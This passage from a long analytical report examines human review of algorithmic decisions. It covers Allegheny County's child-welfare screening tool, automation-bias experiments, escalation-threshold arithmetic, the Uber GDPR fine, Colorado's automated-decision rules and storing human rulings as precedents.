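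Staff may also overrule a score out of habit. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said, much as the Allegheny staff did, that it relied on old data and lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to match a score. Reviewers who behave like this avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it, but they may miss useful warnings.

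### Whether discretion reduces bias or moves it

Rittenhouse and colleagues give the tool more credit. They studied 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, reports that involved Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports that involved only white children. Afterward, that gap fell by 3.3 points. It fell most, by 6.0 points, among the highest-scoring reports, where the default applies and staff have the least freedom. Screeners also differed less from one another in how they treated the two groups.

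This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the tool with staff who had no tool. In both studies, staff with the tool had the smallest gap. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues found a much larger improvement than the 0.7 points in the revised table, probably in part because they covered more years and counted reports instead of children.

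Their result also depends on the assumption that nothing else changed the racial gap around 2016. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the paper's three authors, belonged to the team the county hired to develop the tool. Their involvement is a reason to want an independent replication, but it doesn't refute the finding.

The gap among high-scoring reports narrowed because staff investigated more high-scoring families of both races, with a slightly sharper increase for white children, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found. People who think investigations mostly protect children will welcome this, while those who think they mostly harm families will see the same harm spread more evenly. Rittenhouse and colleagues offer some support for the first view. After the tool was introduced, the rate of dismissed reports followed by a child's removal within six months fell by 22% for white families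 and 11% for Black families. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both.

Discretion can also widen a gap. Cheng and colleagues contrast their findings with Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges' departures from a risk tool's recommendations made outcomes more unequal than the tool alone or the judges' earlier decisions had. In a field experiment at another child-protection agency, however, Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) found that access to a score reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. That agency handled few Black families, and its tool gave information without setting a default decision. The effect of discretion therefore seems to depend on who exercises it and on what the tool corrects or distorts, so each organisation has to measure it.

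### The case against the tool's design, and the county's reply

Critics object to the score itself as well as to how staff use it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 502* summarises an American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. Other critics argue that a model trained on the child-welfare system's past decisions predicts the system's future decisions rather than whether a parent is neglecting a child.

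Even a small design choice can involve a value judgment. Staff see the highest score of any child, so a family with five children has five chances to reach the cutoff. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that reports involving Black children tend to list more children, so this choice could raise scores for Black families even though race is not an input. Showing the average instead could hide one child in serious danger.

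The county replies that the tool supports professional judgment and never replaces it. Its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), quoted by Cheng and colleagues, reports that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. A supervisor pointed out that other public records, such as mental-health or criminal records, could still raise poorer families' scores. The second version of the tool, introduced in November 2018, stopped using public assistance as an input. The county also commissioned an ethical review, which found the tool appropriate, chiefly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.

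The tool is still in use, according to the department's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and the county has advised other jurisdictions considering similar models. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings.

### Why Polish clerks rarely changed a profile

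Poland introduced a system in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks entered a person's answers to a fixed list of questions, and software calculated the profile. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reported that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile had the least access to help.

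In Allegheny County, staff dismissed 34% of the reports that the display marked as mandatory investigations. Cheng and colleagues put the share at 21.0%, but they counted children instead of reports and used recalculated scores from data they later replaced. Polish clerks reportedly changed well under 1% of profiles, though this figure is unconfirmed. It is only loosely comparable with the Allegheny figures because it covers every profile, while they cover only the highest scores.

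The rules for justifying a change probably explain part of the difference. HIIG reported that such rules made it hard to move a person to another profile. In Allegheny County, staff need a documented reason only when they dismiss a report that falls under the high-risk default. Otherwise, they can depart from the score freely.

The two systems also gave staff different incentives. Allegheny County told its staff that their judgment came first. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that critics had blamed the earlier Polish system for leaving too much to clerks' discretion, and the government presented the algorithm as a way to standardise their assessments. A clerk who often changed profiles would therefore have worked against the reform's purpose.

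Time may also have mattered. An Allegheny screener has already studied the family's file when the score appears, so disagreeing takes little extra work. A Polish clerk who doubted a profile calculated from set answers would have needed to find out more about the person and then justify changing the profile. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

The clerks appeared to comply, but they did not necessarily approve. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The government later decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

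### Overrides as evidence of what an organisation values

An override shows that a member of staff thought the default was wrong for a particular case. A lack of investigators can't fully explain the overrides in Allegheny County. In the corrected data, 26.4% of children had a score that called for a mandatory investigation, while staff investigated more than 40% of both Black and white children. Staff could therefore have investigated every flagged family, but they chose to investigate some lower-scoring families instead.

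The reasons staff give for overruling the score can show what they disagreed with, which the number of overrides doesn't. If a supervisor dismisses a report because the county has just investigated the same allegation, the score needs more recent data. If she dismisses one because the child is in custody, the county could write an exception for investigations that would serve no purpose. If she dismisses one because swearing at a child is not neglect, she is judging what the county should count as harm.

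The county collects these reasons unevenly. Supervisors must explain why they decide not to investigate a high-scoring family, but staff don't need special approval to investigate a low-scoring one. A manager who read only the documented overrides would learn much more about when staff think the tool is too harsh than about when they think it is too lenient. The county could correct this by asking staff for their reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that agree with the score.

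Screeners' reasons for overruling the score also need checking against what later happened to the families. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners did not learn these outcomes after making their recommendations. A screener could therefore dismiss the same kind of report for years without finding out that children were coming to harm.

Retraining the model would not capture the supervisors' reasons for leaving a family alone, because the model is trained on whether children were later removed from their homes. Someone has to read the supervisors' explanations, decide which should apply to other families, and change the default accordingly.

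## Automation bias in reviewers and the legal tests of real review

Allegheny's call screeners often overruled a score they distrusted, but in many experiments reviewers with years of training have accepted wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. A reviewer can follow incorrect advice despite having evidence against it, which is an error of commission, or fail to act because the system did not prompt her, which is an error of omission.

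A welfare officer at the utility would make an error of commission if she approved a disconnection even though the call notes in front of her mentioned a funeral. She would make an error of omission if the file arrived without an alert and she never opened the notes. Managers will find omissions harder to detect because nothing records the questions an officer didn't think to ask.

### Why reviewers go along with the system

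People check automated outputs less when checking is harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more when they have difficulty corroborating an output, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

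The bereaved customer's case is even harder to check, because no document contains the answer. If difficulty affects value judgments the way it affects diagnoses, reviewers will defer to the system most in the cases that most need their own judgment.

Automation bias gets worse under cognitive load, according to a systematic review cited by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) in *Confirmation bias*. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) write in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that overloaded users either accept the AI's recommendations to save effort or avoid the system altogether.

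Reviewers also learn from experience that the system is usually right. If it makes an error in one file out of fifty, an officer can check forty-nine in a row and find no errors. Her growing trust is reasonable, but it leaves her least alert when she reaches the file with the error.

Finally, disagreement can be risky for the reviewer. If the officer approves the system's recommendation and it turns out badly, she can blame the system, but if she overrules it and the customer never pays, the decision is hers alone. Radiologists face a similar pressure, because a lawyer can use a mistaken override against them in a malpractice case. The Polish clerks who had to justify changing a profile, but not agreeing with one, were in much the same position.

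### Experiments in which the advice was wrong

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows how many mammograms each group rated correctly.

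| Readers | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers lost almost 37 percentage points. The figures don't transfer directly to hospitals, because the system was simulated and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a good product's would be. A lower error rate might make readers trust the system even more.

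Training people to use AI doesn't reliably protect them either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had AI training and could choose whether to consult the language model. Those exposed to erroneous recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower than those whose recommendations contained no errors. In another simulated study, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 healthcare professionals did much better with correct AI support, but were less accurate with incorrect support than with none.

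Some of this effect has little to do with machines. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse whether or not it was labelled as AI output. An organisation that had a junior analyst draft recommendations instead of software might therefore see some of the same deference.

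Other evidence is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot assisted some consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of assisted physicians from those of unassisted physicians. The researchers also found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment. This is good evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's text. However, the researchers did not plant mistakes, so the trial can't show how physicians would have responded to bad advice.

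Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed 37 studies of people working with AI assistance and found contradictory results. Even among studies in which the AI suggested a single answer for the user to accept or reject, some found automation bias in domain experts and others did not. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the contradictions to poorly described tasks, a lack of realistic context and too little testing with intended users. They also note that experts can often decide from the raw data and so have less need for an explanation of each recommendation. An officer who has handled bereavement accounts for ten years may therefore be harder to mislead than a volunteer in a laboratory, though the mammogram results suggest that she could still be misled.

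### Experiments on equal treatment

All the cases in the medical experiments had a correct answer, so the experiments measured whether reviewers caught factual errors. Two European studies came closer to testing value judgments by examining whether reviewers would resist advice that treated groups unequally.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on how people use advice in public-sector decisions. Participants received a prediction, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt it. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result and also tested for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. Participants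 showed this tendency whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

Selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants differ from the general public in other ways, and the researchers couldn't repeat the experiment without the scandal.

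The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Those who saw recommendations from a discriminatory system were as likely to follow them as those who saw recommendations from a system designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

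This last finding matters for escalation because a reviewer may see that a recommendation is unfair and still approve it, believing her employer wants her to. A clear statement that fairness outranks the company's short-term interest might change her decision, but better displays of the evidence wouldn't. These experiments cover only part of the problem. Most organisations already prohibit discrimination on paper, but they have no rule for how long to leave a bereaved customer alone.

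### The escalation threshold when reviewers miss errors

With a review cost of £5 and an error cost of £40, Chow's rule gave a threshold of 0.875, on the assumption that reviewers always get the case right. Automation bias undermines this assumption in a particular way, because reviewers make their mistakes on the same files as the system. Let b be the share of wrong outputs that reviewers leave uncorrected. If p is the system's confidence, acting still has an expected cost of (1 − p) × error cost. Escalating now costs

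review cost + b × (1 − p) × error cost.

Escalating is therefore cheaper when

(1 − b) × (1 − p) × error cost > review cost,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − review cost ÷ ((1 − b) × error cost).

The threshold falls slowly at first and then quickly:

| Share of wrong outputs left uncorrected (b) | Escalation threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.875 | 0 |

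At b = 0.875, escalation never saves money. Reviewers would stop only one wrong output in eight, so even if an output were certain to be wrong, a £5 review would prevent only £5 of expected loss.

In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers got 54.5% of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. If the utility's officers missed errors at that rate, the threshold would be about 0.73. At the inexperienced readers' rate of 80.2%, it would be about 0.37. These comparisons are rough because the radiologists would have misread some mammograms without bad advice, and reviewing debt files is a different task from reading mammograms.

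The formula also ignores correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, for example, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. The clinician's first diagnosis matched the AI's in 801 assessments. In 33 of these, both were right, but the clinician then switched to a wrong answer. Suppose the utility's officers wrongly change 5% of correct outputs and miss half of the wrong ones. Escalating then costs an extra 0.05 × p × £40, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.68.

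Improving the reviews may be a better response to these results than sending fewer cases to staff. Sending fewer cases would cost less if the reviews couldn't be improved, but it would leave customers with the errors. At p = 0.6 and b = 0.5, a £5 review prevents £8 of expected loss, so it saves £3 on average. A slower review that cost £8 but cut b to 0.25 would prevent £12 of expected loss and save £4.

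For value-laden edge cases, b is harder to define. An organisation can't count the wrong outputs its reviewers missed until it has decided which outputs are wrong. The utility could instead measure how much a recommendation influences its officers. It would take files in which the system recommends disconnection and hide the recommendation in a random half of them. If officers disconnected 30% of customers when they couldn't see the recommendation and 45% when they could, the recommendation would have changed the outcome for 15 customers in every hundred. The utility would still have to judge whether that influence was good, since a recommendation may remind officers of a policy they ought to follow. But it would know that some of the judgments it attributes to staff come from the software.

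### Showing the recommendation later

The simplest remedy is to have the officer record her own view before she sees the system's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians when shown first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes research in *Nature Medicine* that suggests interfaces should make users commit to an initial hypothesis before they see the AI's output.

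People who commit to an answer first can still change it, however. In the ear study, clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 assessments, and they adopted the AI's answer in 79.2% of these. Professors did so less often than senior residents (65.8% against 84.0%). Deferring was usually wise, because 95.9% of the adopted answers were correct, while clinicians who rejected the AI's answer ended up right only 31.7% of the time. After seeing the AI's output, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. All the clinicians gave a diagnosis first, so the study doesn't show whether doing so helped.

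A recorded first view would be useful to an organisation even if it didn't change many decisions. If an officer first writes "suspend for three months" and then approves disconnection, the change is on file and a manager can ask about it. This takes longer, because the officer has to work through every file as if she had no help, so the utility might reserve the procedure for bereavements, forced entry and other cases where the outcome depends on her judgment.

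### Asking for reasons and showing both sides

If the utility asks reviewers for reasons, it should require them for approvals as well as overrides, and the reasons should refer to the particular customer. For example, a reviewer could write that the customer's sister has taken over the account and wants to start paying next month, which a colleague can check. The utility should not accept "Agree with system" as a reason.

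More checking does not guarantee better judgment. In one of two experiments, Recchia and colleagues had participants check a language model's long answers through online research. Afterwards, participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. They may have looked for evidence to support what the model had already told them.

In the other experiment, 192 participants answered difficult two-option questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both options. This produced no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong. The questions were factual and the participants were not experts, so the result supports a trial rather than a general policy. The method seems well suited to value-laden edge cases, where there are usually reasonable arguments for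 both options. The officer handling the bereaved customer's case could read the best arguments for a three-month suspension and for an immediate repayment plan side by side, without a recommendation.

Evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that seeing a language model's reasoning helped physicians correct its errors. Both results could hold if explanations help mainly when they contain a step that the reader can recognise as false. An explanation of a value judgment may contain no such step, since a fluent argument for disconnection could get every fact right and still give too little weight to grief.

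A warning about the system's reliability takes less effort than any of these. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 72 physicians in which a cue about the model's accuracy, combined with a traffic-light rating, raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 percentage points. In a dispute over values, though, a green light could mislead the officer, because it might show only what past staff usually did.

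### Planting errors and limiting the number of files

An organisation can also test its reviewers by adding files with known errors to their normal work. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The method keeps reviewers alert, because they know errors will turn up, and lets the organisation estimate b.

Suppose the utility plants 40 wrong recommendations in a quarter and its officers approve 10 of them. The estimate of b is 0.25, but with so few files the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40. The utility would need several quarters of results, or more planted files, before it adjusted the threshold. It would also have to intercept the planted files before they affected a real customer, and tell staff about the programme in advance so that it doesn't feel like a trap.

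An organisation can use planted errors to test officers on a question of values only after it has decided the answer, because otherwise it has no basis for marking them wrong. For example, if the head of customer welfare has ruled that collection stops for three months after a death, the company can plant a file that breaks this ruling and see which officers notice.

Limiting how many files each officer gets directly addresses the shortage of time. An officer who has seven hours for 84 files can spend five minutes on each. If it takes twelve minutes to read the call notes and consider the options, she can properly review 35. For the other 49, the company can hire more officers, leave the supply on while the files wait, or admit that the system is deciding them. The evidence for such limits is mostly indirect and comes from the research on workload. A limit also works only if managers don't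 judge officers by how fast they clear the queue.

### Whether required review protects poor systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. He finds that people mostly can't review algorithms as the policies expect, so the policies offer a false sense of security. The policies then legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm. They also let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

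The threshold calculation illustrates his concern. If the utility's system wrongly recommends 200 disconnections a year and officers miss half of these errors, 100 customers wrongly lose their supply. The company can truthfully tell each one that a member of staff reviewed the decision. If anyone is blamed, it will probably be the officer, who had five minutes for the review and no say in the system's design. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

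Review sometimes works, as it did for many of the wrong scores in Allegheny County. Green could answer that few organisations give reviewers the same access to records and authority to disagree that the county did.

Gaube and colleagues instead propose designing oversight as a system with several layers. One person might correct individual outputs in real time, while developers look for patterns over weeks and a compliance officer enforces legal duties. An officer who approves a bad disconnection may not notice anything unusual, but an analyst who sees that disconnections after a death have doubled can have the system changed. This answers part of Green's objection, because the system no longer relies on one person to catch everything. The framework still needs testing, and they accept that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

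Green's argument is strongest where reviewers are supposed to catch mistakes. But when a case depends on an unsettled value, the organisation escalates it because someone with authority has to choose, and a more accurate algorithm wouldn't remove that need. Automation bias is still a threat, because an officer who defers to the recommendation hasn't made the choice that the organisation authorised her to make.

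Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the justification. The demand for evidence applies equally to a company, which could run trials with planted errors before launching a system. Public approval is harder to require of a private company because it has no electorate, although a regulator such as Ofgem could partly fill that role.

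### Uber and the European test

Lawmakers have begun to require some of this evidence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the organisation must then offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result. The scope of this right therefore depends heavily on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as "solely" automated.

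The Dutch data protection authority applied this article to Uber in 2026 and fined the company €824,990,000. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, explains that Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud, and permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had unlawfully made fully automated decisions and had failed to tell drivers about them. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

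Whether a driver has committed fraud is partly a factual question, but how low a rating should be before a driver loses their income is a value judgement. The software applied a rating threshold to each driver without anyone considering whether it was right in their case.

Hennis, a consultant, suggests three tests of his own for a real review. The reviewer needs the authority to reach a different outcome, the reasons this person was flagged, and the time, training and standing to disagree. He adds that reviewers should use their authority often enough to prove it is real. He also points out that the duty rests with the organisation that decides about the person. A utility that bought its collection software could require the supplier to test and document it, but would still have to provide the reviewer.

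### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations use a similar distinction. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology falls outside that definition only if the person who decides knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, enacted in May 2026, sets a lower threshold for coverage. It applies when an output "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a person makes the final choice. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, objected that this was much broader than California's approach and wanted a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law where a person keeps full authority over the decision.

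In August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed two alternative standards for material influence. Byte Back (2026) notes that they differed mainly in how hard it would be for an organisation to show that its staff had judged independently. Under one standard, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an employer could show this with evidence that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the system's output. That would have rewarded companies for using the remedy of showing staff the recommendation later.

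Colorado adopted its final version on 19 November. As Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports, the state presumes that a score, ranking, classification or recommendation influenced the decision if the organisation reviewed it before or during the decision. The organisation can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided, such as evidence that she:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
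- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the subject-matter expertise to conduct her own review

Evidence that the organisation made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts towards rebutting the presumption. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but her employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. Her employer can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

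This is largely consistent with the experiments, since time, independent information and authority all make deference less likely. The inconsistent decision is the weakest item because a reviewer's willingness to override the system doesn't show that she was right to do so. In the ear study, most clinicians who rejected the AI's answer were wrong. A company could also encourage a few harmless overrides each month to build a record. Planted errors would provide better evidence of real review, but using them would also document the company's own failures. Regulators could reduce this deterrent by giving credit for honest testing.

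If a decision covered by the law has an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can then ask for a human review, which the organisation must confirm within 10 days and complete within 45. Staney reports that AI "may not assist" in that review. Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the Act requires a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The August draft went further on independence, calling for someone other than the original decision-maker or a subordinate "whenever feasible", according to Ogletree Deakins.

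An organisation must provide this review only where it is commercially reasonable. That depends on factors including the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). These factors resemble the costs in Chow's rule, but under the Colorado rules the company must support a refusal with specific evidence.

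The rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, but many decisions that raise value questions fall outside the Act. The statute, published by the Colorado General Assembly, excludes content moderation, as well as customer-service triage that doesn't materially affect access to a covered service. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the state's position that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, so a county that screened families as Allegheny does would be exempt.

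The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. In early December 2026 the rules were adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the Act in federal court and had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file a motion. Under an order in that case, the attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on the motion (Moore & Van Allen, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026).

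Colorado's evidence requirements concern the reviewer's independence from the system's output, but a value-laden edge case may also require independence from the company's policy. Suppose the utility's welfare officer has an hour for the bereaved customer's file, reads every note and is free to reject the software's recommendation. If she has no power to suspend a debt that meets the written conditions for disconnection, she would still have to disconnect the customer, even if her employer could produce good evidence that she reviewed the case independently.

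## Turning human rulings into precedents for later cases

Suppose the utility lets its welfare officer suspend a debt, and she stops collection from the bereaved customer for three months. Her ruling protects only that household unless the company stores it, with its facts and reasons, as a precedent for later cases. Without that precedent, the next widow's file goes into the same queue and may reach an officer who sees things differently.

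### From the widow to the next customer

When the widow's file arrives, the system searches past rulings for similar cases. It might find that staff once suspended collection from a man in hospital until he went home, and that they immediately offered a repayment plan to a woman who had lost her job. Neither ruling clearly fits a death in the household, so the system pauses collection and escalates the file. The officer makes her ruling, and the head of customer welfare approves it as a precedent because it will in effect change the rule for later customers.

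The record needs to contain more than the outcome:

| Part of the record | Entry for the widow |
|---|---|
| Facts that mattered | Her husband died five weeks ago, and he paid most of the bills |
| Facts that made no difference | She owes £340 and did not answer ten calls |
| Outcome | No collection for three months, then an offer of a repayment plan |
| Reasons | She needs time to grieve, and her income has fallen |
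| Authority | The welfare officer decided, and the head of customer welfare approved |
| Disagreement | One officer would have offered the repayment plan at once |
| Review date | Twelve months after the ruling |

If another customer's husband dies and he too paid most of the bills, every fact that mattered to the earlier ruling is the same, so the system follows the precedent and stops collection without asking anyone.

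Suppose another customer has the same debt and an equally recent death in the family, but the person who died was her brother, who lived elsewhere and never contributed to her bills. The system retrieves the widow's case and must either follow it or distinguish it, which means setting it aside because a relevant fact differs. This customer may need time to grieve, but her income hasn't changed. The record of the widow's case doesn't show whether grief alone would have justified three months, so the system escalates this customer's file too. If the company had stored only "suspend for three months after a death in the family", the system would have applied the ruling to her automatically.

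Suppose the officer gives her one month. A later customer has lost a son who stayed with her at weekends and paid part of the rent. Her case resembles both earlier cases, which staff decided differently, so it goes to staff as well.

### Case law grounding

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a simple version of this procedure, which they had first released in 2023. Their software finds the 15 past cases most similar to the new one by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring how close the embeddings are. The decision-maker then marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable. The software adopts the most common outcome among the chosen precedents, or the outcome of the closest case if there is a tie.

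People made their selections on a web page. In the automated version, the language model GPT-4 Turbo compared the new case with each past case in a separate prompt and answered "relevant" or "not relevant". For comparison, other participants and the same model made decisions using written rules.

One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three communities on Reddit, a discussion site. The correct answer was whatever the community's moderators had done. The other task was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as a particular group would. One group had been targets of toxic posts, and the other had only seen them. The correct answer was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. The researchers recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers who belonged to the relevant communities or groups.

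The table shows how many percentage points more accurate decisions were with precedents than with written rules.

| Community or group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Coronavirus forum | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Games forum | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole forum | +3.3 | +10.6 |

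The differences were statistically significant everywhere except in AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents had less to clarify there because its moderators were lenient towards ambiguous comments.

After choosing their precedents, human participants also gave their own verdict, which the precedents did not restrict. In the four groups where counting the precedents beat the written rules, these free verdicts did not clearly beat the rules. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than decisions from the rules. Showing staff similar cases may therefore not be enough to make their decisions consistent.

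These results are promising, but the samples are small. Each participant judged only ten cases, and the human figure for the Coronavirus forum comes from one batch of ten comments. "Accuracy" here again means agreement with earlier human judgments, so a method that copies those judgments has an advantage.

An organisation that has just started collecting precedents should expect less from them. When Chen and Zhang simulated retrieving only one or three cases, accuracy became unpredictable, and sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the correct outcome. A utility with two bereavement rulings on file has few relevant cases to retrieve, even if its software is set to return more.

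The method also never escalates a case to staff. If the chosen precedents disagree, the software follows the majority, and if none applies, it still adopts the outcome of the closest retrieved case. The widow would have received the same treatment as either the hospital patient or the woman who lost her job, depending on whose file was more like hers. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that conflicting precedents would lead a court to reason further. The utility should send a case to staff when no precedent applies or when precedents conflict, even if a narrow majority favours one outcome. A three-to-two split between suspension and a repayment plan suggests that officers disagree, which counting precedents can't resolve.

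### Preparing cases in advance

Value-laden edge cases may be rare, so a collection of real rulings can take years to build. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes filling it sooner by varying the facts of "seed" cases and asking people to judge the results.

The researchers demonstrated the first steps with legal advice. They collected 33 questions that someone might ask an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum. In August 2023 they held six online workshops at which 20 legal experts discussed which facts affected what kind of answer was appropriate. One question came from the owner of a mobile-game company that sold its users' data. The experts wanted to know where the company operated, whether children played its games and whether its advertisers also collected data.

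GPT-4 then rewrote the question to vary one of these facts at a time. In one version the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected it for themselves, and in a third they shared it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public rate five kinds of response to each version, from a refusal to detailed advice, for appropriateness and possible harm. They can also correct versions that make no sense. The repository stores each case with the judgments about which responses are appropriate. A question without a close precedent would become a new case in the repository.

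The utility could vary the widow's case in the same way. Its officers might list who died, how long ago, and who paid the bills, then rule on a customer whose brother has died before any such customer appears. If they would suspend collection five weeks after a death but not two years after it, ruling on intervals in between would show roughly where their view changes. The public's ratings could inform these rulings, but someone with authority over debt policy would have to make them. Officers may also judge an invented customer differently from one whose calls they have heard.

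Feng and colleagues present a process and don't test whether a system with such a repository makes better decisions.

### Agreeing on a case without agreeing why

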